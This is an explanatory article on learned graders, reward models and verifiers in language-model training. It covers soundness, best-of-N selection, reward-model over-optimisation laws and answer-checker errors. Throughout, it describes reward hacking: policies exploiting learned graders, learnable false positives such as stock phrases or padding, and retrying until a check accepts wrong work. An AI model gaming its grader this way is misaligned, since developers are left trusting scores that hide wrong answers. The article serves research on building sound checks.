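# Learned verifiers and reward models in place of ground-truth checks

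## What a grader is and what soundness means for one

A grader is a procedure that scores a model's output. Developers of large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots) use graders to pick the best of several candidate answers, to compare models and, above all, to train models, which current methods do by making high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks the grader can be a ground-truth check, a fixed procedure that settles whether an answer is correct, for instance by comparing a number with an answer key or by running a program. Most of what people want from a language model has no such check. Nobody can write an answer key for an essay or a medical explanation, and no computer can execute a proof written in ordinary prose. For such tasks, developers train or prompt a second model, called a learned grader, to grade the first.

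Learned graders extend coverage, the range of tasks that can be scored, but they give up soundness. A grader is sound if it never accepts wrong work, no matter who produced it or how hard they tried to get it accepted. A learned grader can be right on almost every answer its developers tested and still accept some wrong answers they didn't test, and a training run that tries millions of answers may well produce some of those.

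### How a score trains a model

The model in training is called the policy. A common recipe, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), works on groups of answers. The policy writes several answers to the same question, the grader gives each one a reward, and the training procedure compares every reward with the others in its group. For answer *i* with reward *r_i* in a group of *G* answers, the group-relative advantage is

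A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where *std* is the standard deviation. An answer that scores above the group mean has a positive advantage, and the update raises the probability of the words in it; an answer below the mean loses probability. A cap limits how much the probabilities in one update count, and a penalty applies to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference copy, usually the model it started as.

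Suppose a check scores 16 answers to a question, giving 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones. If four are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87 and the others get −0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation causes this jump. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this division gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. When all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

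The formula does not include correctness. Suppose that all 16 answers are wrong and the grader accepts one of them by mistake. That answer also gets an advantage of 3.87, and the policy moves towards it as strongly as it would towards a right one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) likewise conclude that the method amplifies whatever the grader accepts. It therefore helps to separate the proxy reward, the score on which the policy trains, from the true reward, the score that an exact check would have given. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stays flat or falls.

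Training can produce so many graded answers that no developer reads more than a small fraction of them. For the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step and ran 10,400 steps, which comes to more than five million graded answers.

### Kinds of check

| Check | How it scores | What someone must supply | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
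| Answer key | Extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one | Questions with a short, known answer | Maths problems with a numerical result, multiple choice |
| Program run | Executes the code on test cases | Tests that cover the required behaviour | Programming |
| Proof checker | Applies the rules of logic to each step of a formal proof | A statement and a proof in a formal language such as Lean | Mathematics that someone has formalised |
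| Reward model | Returns a number standing for quality | Many comparisons between answers, or labels on them | Any task where people or models can say which answer is better |
| Learned verifier | Says whether an answer, a step or a proof is correct | Examples with correctness labels | Reasoning in ordinary language |
| LLM judge | Reads the answer and returns a verdict or a mark | A prompt, sometimes with a reference answer | Almost any text |
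| Rubric | Lists weighted criteria for one prompt, which a judge marks as met or not met | Criteria for every prompt | Open questions on which experts can list what a good answer contains |

Answer keys, program runs and proof checkers are ground-truth checks, and training on their verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These checks only work when someone already knows the answer or can specify in code or logic what would count as a correct one. An LLM judge needs little more than a prompt, so it can grade a much wider range of tasks.

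*DeepSeek-R1* describes both approaches. For maths, the developers required the final answer in a fixed format and matched it against the key. For competition programming, they ran the code on test cases. They used no reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. Ordinary user requests had no exact check, so the developers trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. To produce the helpfulness pairs, they had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair four times with the order shuffled, and kept only the pairs with a clear margin. The developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

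### Soundness against every prover

The exact meaning of soundness comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s. An interactive proof has two parties. The prover makes a claim and may have unlimited computing power. The verifier is a fast algorithm that does not trust the prover; it can send queries, and at the end it accepts or rejects. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, carry this over to AI models. Write *x* for a question, *F\*(x)* for its correct answer and *y* for the answer that a model gives. A verifier then has to satisfy two conditions:

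- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover such that, for every *x*, the verifier accepts *F\*(x)* with probability 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover, every *x* and every *y* that differs from *F\*(x)*, the verifier accepts *y* with probability at most *s*, the soundness error.

Completeness requires only that some prover can get correct answers accepted, while soundness must hold against every prover, including one that has read the verifier's code and has unlimited time to look for flaws in it.

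A grader can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything, so either condition is trivial to meet without the other. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, study verifiers that check reasoning one step at a time. They note that when a verifier accepts a wrong step, the system builds further steps on it, whereas when it rejects a right step, the system often only needs to try again.

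Amit and colleagues give an example in which the soundness error is exactly zero. A prover claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both, is 53. As evidence it sends two whole numbers, 1 and −1. The verifier confirms that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 equals 53 and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can exceed 53. A prover that claims 51 fails because 51 does not divide 212. A prover that claims 1 passes the division test but cannot find two whole-number multipliers that make the sum equal 1, because every such sum is a multiple of 53. No evidence exists that would make the verifier accept a false claim. The verifier needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, and never has to find the divisor itself.

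Amit and colleagues then trained a small language model to produce such evidence for pairs of numbers up to 10,000. With ordinary training, the model gave the right divisor 99.8% of the time but proved none of its answers. After training on example proofs that spelled out the intermediate steps, it was right 98.6% of the time and supplied a valid proof 96.0% of the time. The 96.0% is an average over the kind of inputs in the test, and the model might do much worse on other inputs. The verifier's guarantee that every answer it accepts is right holds for every input. It rejects the other answers, including right answers (about 2.6% of the total) that came without a valid proof. More generally, if a verifier with soundness error *s* accepts a share *β* of a model's answers, at least *β* − *s* of the answers are right, and this bound can be calculated without an answer key.

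The guarantee holds because a person wrote the verifier and proved from its specification that *s* is small. No one has a specification that would allow such a proof for a neural network of any size. Amit and colleagues therefore keep the verifier fixed and hand-written, and train only the prover.

### What a measured error rate leaves open

For a learned grader, developers measure error rates instead. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, defines the false-positive rate as the share of *wrong* answers that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of *correct* answers that it rejects. Both rates are averages over the answers the developer happened to collect. Ray adds that a measured false-positive rate of zero applies only to the generated test cases, not to all possible answers.

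Amit and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that does not tell the student whether this answer is right. A developer who relies on a grader with 95% accuracy is in a similar but worse position, because a policy in training shifts towards whatever the grader accepts, whereas the student's question does not change in response to the model's weaknesses.

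A policy can get a wrong answer past a grader just by trying repeatedly. If a grader accepts each wrong answer with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, a policy that keeps submitting new wrong answers has about a 50% chance of getting one accepted after 14 tries and a 95% chance after about 60. A sound verifier with a small *s* can counter this by repeating its random checks, because each independent run multiplies the chance of error by *s*. Rerunning a deterministic neural grader doesn't reduce the chance of error, because it always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

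Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat training as choosing a verifier from a class of *H* candidates, one of which is perfect. If the developer wants an error rate of at most *ε* on solutions from the same source as the training data, with probability 1 − *δ*, then (1/*ε*)(ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*)) labelled solutions suffice. With a million candidates, and *ε* and *δ* both at 1%, that is about 1,840 solutions. But they describe this guarantee as "not secure against adaptive use". A model that learns where its reasoning failed can replace the offending step and try again until something passes, and by then its solutions no longer resemble those used to measure the error.

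Their stronger goal is a verifier that, on most problems, accepts no faulty solution, whatever its source. If each problem has only a few model solutions and the training data list them all, the number of examples needed still grows with the logarithm of *H*. If a problem has many correct solutions and the training data include just one of them, chosen at random, the number can grow in proportion to *H*, so a million candidates can require about a million examples. This is a worst-case result, and classes with a convenient structure need fewer. It still suggests why soundness can take many more examples to achieve than low error on a test set. Even the stronger guarantee covers only problems like those in training.

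Developers might also train the grader against an adversary. The lecture slides *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) summarise theoretical results on games between a learned prover and a learned verifier. Any equilibrium of such a game is complete and sound if the verifier commits to its strategy first, but may not be if the prover commits first or both move at once. This is encouraging in principle, but nothing guarantees that a training run has reached an equilibrium, and a grader trained on earlier answers has not faced the best attack on it.

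How far error rates drift in practice is not well documented. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published rates come from fixed sets of outputs, but they cite one learned verifier, working without reference answers, that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers. Its catch rate fell to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. *DeepSeekMath* allows for such drift by retraining its reward model on the policy's latest answers, with 10% of older data mixed in.

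### How many accepted answers are right

Even where the error rates hold steady, they do not directly tell a developer how far to trust an accepted answer. That depends on how often the policy is right to begin with. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

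Suppose that only 1% of answers to a hard task are correct, and that the grader accepts 90% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about 15% of the accepted answers (90 of 585) are correct. On a task where the policy is right half the time, about 95% of the answers accepted by the same grader are correct.

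Improving completeness barely helps on the hard task, since accepting every correct answer would raise the share only to 17%. To reach 90%, the false-positive rate *f* would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A sound check has an *f* of zero, so the share is 100% however rarely the policy succeeds. False positives therefore matter most on hard problems, where correct answers are rare.

About 56% of groups of 16 answers to such hard questions would contain at least one accepted wrong answer, and about 13% would contain at least one accepted correct answer. Training on these verdicts need not fail, because a correct answer gets 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.05, and the difference, 0.85, still favours correct answers. Gupta and Joshi write this difference as *J* = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate). If the errors fall at random among the wrong answers, they don't push the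 policy in any consistent direction, and the learning signal before division by the standard deviation is just multiplied by *J*.

The calculation no longer holds when the accepted wrong answers share a feature that the policy can learn to produce at will, such as a stock opening phrase. These false positives are exploitable errors. As the policy produces more answers with that phrase, *f* climbs from 5% towards 100%, and the rate the developer measured before training no longer applies to the answers the grader receives.

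### Mistakes in answer keys and test suites

Ground-truth checks also make errors, and Gupta and Joshi collect the evidence. Wrong reference solutions affect 11% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human verdicts on steps in maths solutions. In a sample of database-query tasks, 62% had annotation errors. Test suites let faulty programs through because they try only some inputs. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%. On 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, an attacker with several attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Answer matching can reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", and a proof checker certifies the formal statement it receives, which may not be the theorem someone meant.

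A test suite is, in effect, a sound check that a program passes those tests, but passing them does not establish that the program is correct. Developers can often close that gap by hand. Ray built a toy code checker with deliberate faults, and it accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the correct return value instead of just the correct printed output cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero on the same cases. Each repair changed a few lines that anyone could read. A learned grader's false positives can't be traced to particular lines of code, so its developers have to collect examples, retrain the model and measure again, on answers that the policy may no longer produce.

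## Searching and training against a learned score: maths word problems (2021) and reward models (2022)

In 2021 large language models still failed at school arithmetic. A model would make one mistake while writing out a solution, never go back to correct it, and carry the error through to the answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tried having the model write many solutions and a second model choose among them, which did not require a better solver.

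They first had people write GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and kept 1,000 of them for testing. Every problem had a known answer, so a ground-truth check could supply the training labels. The learned verifier was for new problems, where nobody has the key. The training went as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the human-written solutions, going through the data twice.
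2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the key.
3. They trained a verifier on these 750,000 or so labelled solutions to give the probability that a solution is correct.

They stopped training the generator early. More passes through the data kept improving its single best guess, but its solutions grew more alike, and it became less likely to solve a problem at least once in 100 tries, which left the verifier with no correct solution to pick on more problems. The labels had a known fault, because some solutions reach the right number by wrong reasoning, and the verifier learned to treat these as correct.

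For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score, which is best-of-N with N = 100. With this method, a model of 6 billion parameters did slightly better than a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters that answered once, a gain equivalent to making the model about 30 times larger. However, writing 100 solutions with the small model takes roughly three times as much computation as writing one with the large model. OpenAI also gave part of the test to a small sample of children aged nine to twelve, who scored 60%. The system scored 55%, which was nearly twice the score of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model without a verifier.

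Some results suggested that the verifier's judgement was shallow. With small training sets, the verifier gave no benefit, probably because it memorised the answers to the training problems and learned little about reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse features of a solution rather than checking it thoroughly.

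When they then let the system search through more candidates, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and fell after that. They attributed the fall to longer searches eventually turning up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Suppose that, on some problem, one solution in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than all the others. Best-of-N returns such a solution whenever the batch contains one, which happens about 10% of the time with 100 candidates, 33% with 400, and 96% with 3,200.

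Voting reduces the damage. When the top-ranked solutions voted on the final answer, the best number of voters was three to five for 100 solutions and about 30 for 3,200. In the example, a batch of 3,200 would contain about three of the misleading solutions, which the other 27 voters could outvote.

### What limits selection

The simplest way to use a verifier is to keep sampling until it accepts something. The answer that comes out is then right as often as accepted answers are right in general, and more sampling cannot improve on that share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of success within a budget of N samples. With *p*, *t* and *f* as in the previous section (the share of correct answers, and the verifier's acceptance rates for correct and wrong ones), write *a* = *p·t* for the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted, and *s* = *p·t* + (1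 − *p*)·*f* for the chance that it is accepted at all. Then

success within N samples = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample, tends to 1 as the number of samples grows, so the first factor is the ceiling. On the hard task of the previous section, with *p* at 1%, *t* at 90% and *f* at 5%, ten samples give a 7% chance of success. A hundred samples give 15%, which is already the ceiling, even though 63% of batches of that size contain a correct answer.

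Gaps this large occur in practice. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Iyengar found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model eventually produced a right answer to 98% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer got only about 43% right. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern when a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI judges its own candidates. The model's accuracy on programming problems levelled off at every number of candidates tried, and on a mathematics competition it stayed well below what a perfect selector would achieve.

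Using more judges does not always raise the maximum success rate, because their mistakes overlap. Iyengar examined a set of wrong answers to MATH problems, a third of which were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. A majority vote reinforces the most common verdict even when it is wrong, so taking the majority of nine calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

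A better generator can also make a fixed check less reliable. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by this rate almost exactly matched the ranking by strength. Similarly, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one at the same threshold, but in their case this was because all of the larger model's scores were higher. The difference disappeared once Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator.

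A learned verifier usually gives a graded score, so a developer can raise the threshold for accepting an answer and hope that fewer wrong answers pass. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how much this can help. They used the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share *T* of right answers above a threshold against the share *F* of wrong answers above it, for every possible threshold. At each threshold, the accuracy on a given question is again *a*/*s*, with *T* and *F* in place of *t* and *f*.

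Raising the threshold moves *F* towards zero. If some right answers score higher than every wrong answer, *T* is still positive when *F* reaches zero, and accuracy reaches 100%. Otherwise *T* shrinks along with *F*. Near zero, *T* is about *k·F*, where *k* is the slope of the curve at that end, so *F* cancels and

limit = p·k / (p·k + 1 − p)

The slope *k* measures how much more common the very highest scores are among right answers than among wrong ones. When *p* is 1%, a slope of 18 gives a limit of 15%, and a limit of 90% would need a slope of 891. Best-of-N converges to the same limit as resampling. If the curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right, resampling does at least as well as best-of-N for a given number of samples.

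Results from small searches are therefore a poor guide to large ones. For best-of-2, accuracy is *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*A*, where *A* is the area under the whole ROC curve, or the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. For very large N, only the curve's slope at the highest scores matters, and two verifiers with the same area can have very different slopes there. On one GSM8K question, Dorner and colleagues compared several verifiers that performed almost identically up to three samples and then diverged. Over the full test set, a 4-billion-parameter verifier did about as well as a 32-billion-parameter one in small searches but fell behind as the search grew.

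They also proved that best-of-N accuracy on a question never falls as N grows if the ROC curve is concave. Accuracy can fall only if wrong answers are relatively more common among the very highest scores than among slightly lower ones. If every problem in the 2021 work had had a concave curve, average accuracy could not have fallen beyond 400 solutions, except by chance. In the example with one misleading solution in 1,000, *k* is zero, and accuracy approaches zero as N grows.

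Dorner and colleagues suggest that this limit on resampling may also apply to training the generator with reinforcement learning against a fixed verifier. Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise, and a penalty on KL divergence keeps the policy near its starting point. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal policy converges to the distribution produced by resampling until the verifier accepts an answer.

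### The over-optimisation laws of 2022

For requests without a right or wrong answer, developers had begun to train reward models on human comparisons of answers, and they knew that optimising too hard against these models made answers worse. Measuring how much worse would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

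The researchers treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary written instructions, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy, with 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout. They scaled the scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold score.

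They optimised in two ways, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and measured the amount of optimisation in both by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N this has an exact value. Give each answer a rank *u* between 0 and 1 according to its proxy score. Ordinary samples have uniformly distributed ranks, while the best of *n* samples has density *n·u*^(*n* − 1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over best-of-*n* answers. The average of log *u* over those answers is −1/*n*, so

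KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. Searching 100 answers thus costs 3.6 units of KL, and 60,000 answers cost about 10.

With *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive and depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then ran a search of 60,000 and found that the formula predicted the result well. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it is probably inaccurate near that point.

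The gold score peaks where its derivative with respect to *d* is zero. For best-of-N, the derivative is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log *d* − β, so the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is β*d*.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration. Best-of-N then peaks at *d* = 2, or a KL of 4, which takes just under 148 samples:

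| Samples searched | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Ten samples bring most of the gain. After its peak, the gain shrinks slowly as more samples are drawn, because KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. In this example, losing the whole gain would take more samples than anyone could practically draw.

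Nothing similar slows the growth of KL in reinforcement learning. In these runs KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. With the same α and β, the second formula peaks at *d* = e³, about 20, which is a KL of around 400. The two methods had different coefficients in the experiments, so the heights of the two illustrative peaks can't be compared. But reinforcement learning did use far more KL than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead of KL.

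Such averages hide how scores vary on a single question. Of ten answers the policy gave to "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, it was one about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

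### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant and β fell as the proxy grew. The fall in β has a strong effect because the position of the peak in the second formula depends exponentially on α/β. In the illustrative case, halving β would move the peak from *d* = e³ to *d* = e⁷.

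More training data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance, and larger models needed nearly as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass this threshold. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

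Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate its grader deliberately. They warn that the laws may not hold for policies that can do so.

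They also tested the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence during training. The penalty made the policy settle earlier but did not raise the gold score at a given KL, so it worked like stopping the run early. They add that this result may depend on the training settings.

Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If a run covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the second formula predicts an extra gold score of β*d* log *k*. This is an argument for the retraining that *DeepSeekMath* used, but Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the stage distances add up to *d*.

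### Why the true score turns down

Part of the trouble is ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. The answers with the highest proxy scores will tend to be good answers that also had lucky errors. For answers with proxy score *x*, the expected true score is

x · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, half of any rise in the proxy score is real. This explains why the gold score lags behind the proxy score, but the gold score would still rise whenever the proxy score did, so something else must cause its decline.

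One candidate is an error with a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but more common than any exponential law would predict. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty does not guard against such errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. A policy can behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally give an answer with an enormous error in its favour. This greatly raises its average reward but hardly changes its KL divergence or its average true quality.

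Suppose that under the starting policy the chance of a reward above *r* is 1/*r*³, which is a heavy tail. Answers with rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that gives such answers in 1% of cases raises the average reward by at least about 10, and its KL from the starting policy is about 0.15. A policy that instead gives answers with rewards above 100,000 in 0.01% of cases raises the average by at least as much, but its KL is only about 0.0024. Raising the threshold further, and reaching it proportionally less often, can make the KL arbitrarily small for the same gain. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a reward above *r* is e^(−*r*), both policies would have a KL of about 10.

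By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper bound. They also note that the heavy-tail theorem only shows that bad policies exist, and a training run may not find one. They think the danger is greater when developers cap KL at a fixed value, because a policy at the cap can still raise its reward by making its rare hacks more extreme.

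They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. On answers written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which has light tails. They also searched for text with extreme scores. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Stronger searches might find worse cases, but neither test gave clear evidence of a heavy tail.

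If reward models have light-tailed errors, the downturn in the 2022 experiments needs another cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent of quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. Gao and colleagues gave a similar explanation. Longer answers may always be better in a reward model's training data, so the model learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data, at lengths where longer is no longer better. They had seen policies produce such overlong answers in other experiments.

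An invented example shows that this is enough to produce a peak. In it, 99% of answers have a true quality that is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their proxy scores equal their true quality. The remaining 1% are padded answers with a true quality of −1, and their proxy scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The average true quality is 1.48 among answers with a proxy score above 1, and 2.15 among those above 2. Above 3, a third of the answers are padded and the average drops to 1.86. Above 4, 88% are padded and the average is −0.37. Neither group's scores have a heavy tail. Padded answers make up most of the highest scorers because their scores vary more than those of the other answers.

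A bounded reward, such as the 2021 verifier's probability, rules out catastrophic gains from a heavy tail, but it does not stop a bad kind of answer from reliably getting the highest scores. The 2021 verifier lost accuracy even though its scores could not exceed 1.

### The 2026 revision: data and the KL budget

The laws of 2022 describe how the gold score depends on KL, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the coefficients depend on the amount of training data. A developer with a fixed set of human comparisons therefore could not calculate how far to optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing part. They find that the achievable gain grows as

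√min{log M, K}

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget.

The formula comes from a simplified model in which the true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two separate limits apply. A policy with a KL budget of *K* can gain at most σ√(2*K*), whatever it knows. And *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, so the policy has no information about any others. The most it can do is pick the best of the answers it knows about that are relevant to the prompt, and the best of *n* normal draws lies only about σ√(2 log *n*) above the average. If a share *q* of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits combine into

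gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

Aouad and colleagues also constructed a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of this bound. It still holds when the comparisons are noisy.

Suppose that 1% of answers are relevant to a given prompt. With 600 comparisons the gain cannot exceed about 2.3 standard deviations, and with 300,000 it cannot exceed about 4.2, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the maximum gain. The KL above which the amount of data, rather than the KL, limits the gain rises from 2.6 to 8.7, or from about 35 samples to about 16,000 in best-of-N. In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

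A gold reward model of 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons used to train proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers searched up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any N. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks as the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, against 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, too close to √(log *M*) to choose between them from this proxy's data. For the two larger proxies, trained on noise-free labels, √(log *M*) fitted better than log *M*. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, √(log *M*) still explained around 95% of the variation.

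Each training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger data sets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the measured benefit of larger data sets may come from the greater variety of prompts.

The new law is also narrower than the 2022 laws. It gives the highest gain that a given amount of data can support, and the formula is flat beyond that point. The theoretical proxy scores each answer by its expected quality given all the comparisons, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected true score. A trained reward model has no such guarantee, and the 2022 laws still describe the fall in true score beyond the peak.

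To imitate reinforcement learning, Aouad and colleagues took the 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt and gave more weight to those with high proxy scores. They did not train a policy or test human preferences. Reweighting can make a rare answer common, but it cannot add answers missing from the samples. A policy in real training can start producing such answers, for which its reward model has had no comparisons to learn from.

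## A fine-tuned answer checker in maths training (2025)

In 2025, developers training models on maths problems could compare an answer with the answer key using either a rule-based or a model-based checker. A rule-based checker is a program with hand-written rules for recognising equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2. A model-based checker is a language model that judges whether the answer and the key match. Its task is much easier than that of the 2021 verifier, which had to judge solutions without a key.

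*DeepSeek-R1* argues for rules over learned graders on reasoning tasks, whether the graders score final answers or single steps. Its reasons are that learned graders can be exploited and that retraining them during a run takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. The exploitation it documents involved a helpfulness reward model, whose reward rose during training while the policy got worse at competitive programming. That model graded general quality without an answer key, so the example is weaker evidence about a model that only compares an answer with the key.

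Relying on rule-based checks limited what the developers could train on. Their 26,000 maths questions all had a number, an expression or an equation as the answer, and they left out proofs because these are hard to check. Their science questions were all multiple choice. They did use a model-based checker when collecting about 600,000 worked solutions for the policy to imitate. For some questions, DeepSeek-V3 compared the answers with a reference, and the developers kept only those it judged correct. A wrong verdict at that stage can add a bad example to the data, but the policy cannot keep adjusting its answers to get more such verdicts.

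### What the rules reject

Rule-based checkers can reject many right answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two LLMs recheck 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong. Both models judged 38.5% of these answers to be right. The researchers read 200 of them and found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it is not the checker's false-negative rate.

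A question gives no training signal if the rules reject every right answer to it. Early in one training run, the rules accepted no answers to 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the LLMs. If the rules accept only some of the right answers, the rest count as failures. Suppose four of eight answers are right, two written as π/4 and two as 45°, and the rules accept only π/4. The accepted answers have an advantage of 1.73, while the right answers in degrees have −0.58, the same as the wrong ones. A policy can partly adapt by learning the accepted format, but about 20% of all answers over the run were still false negatives.

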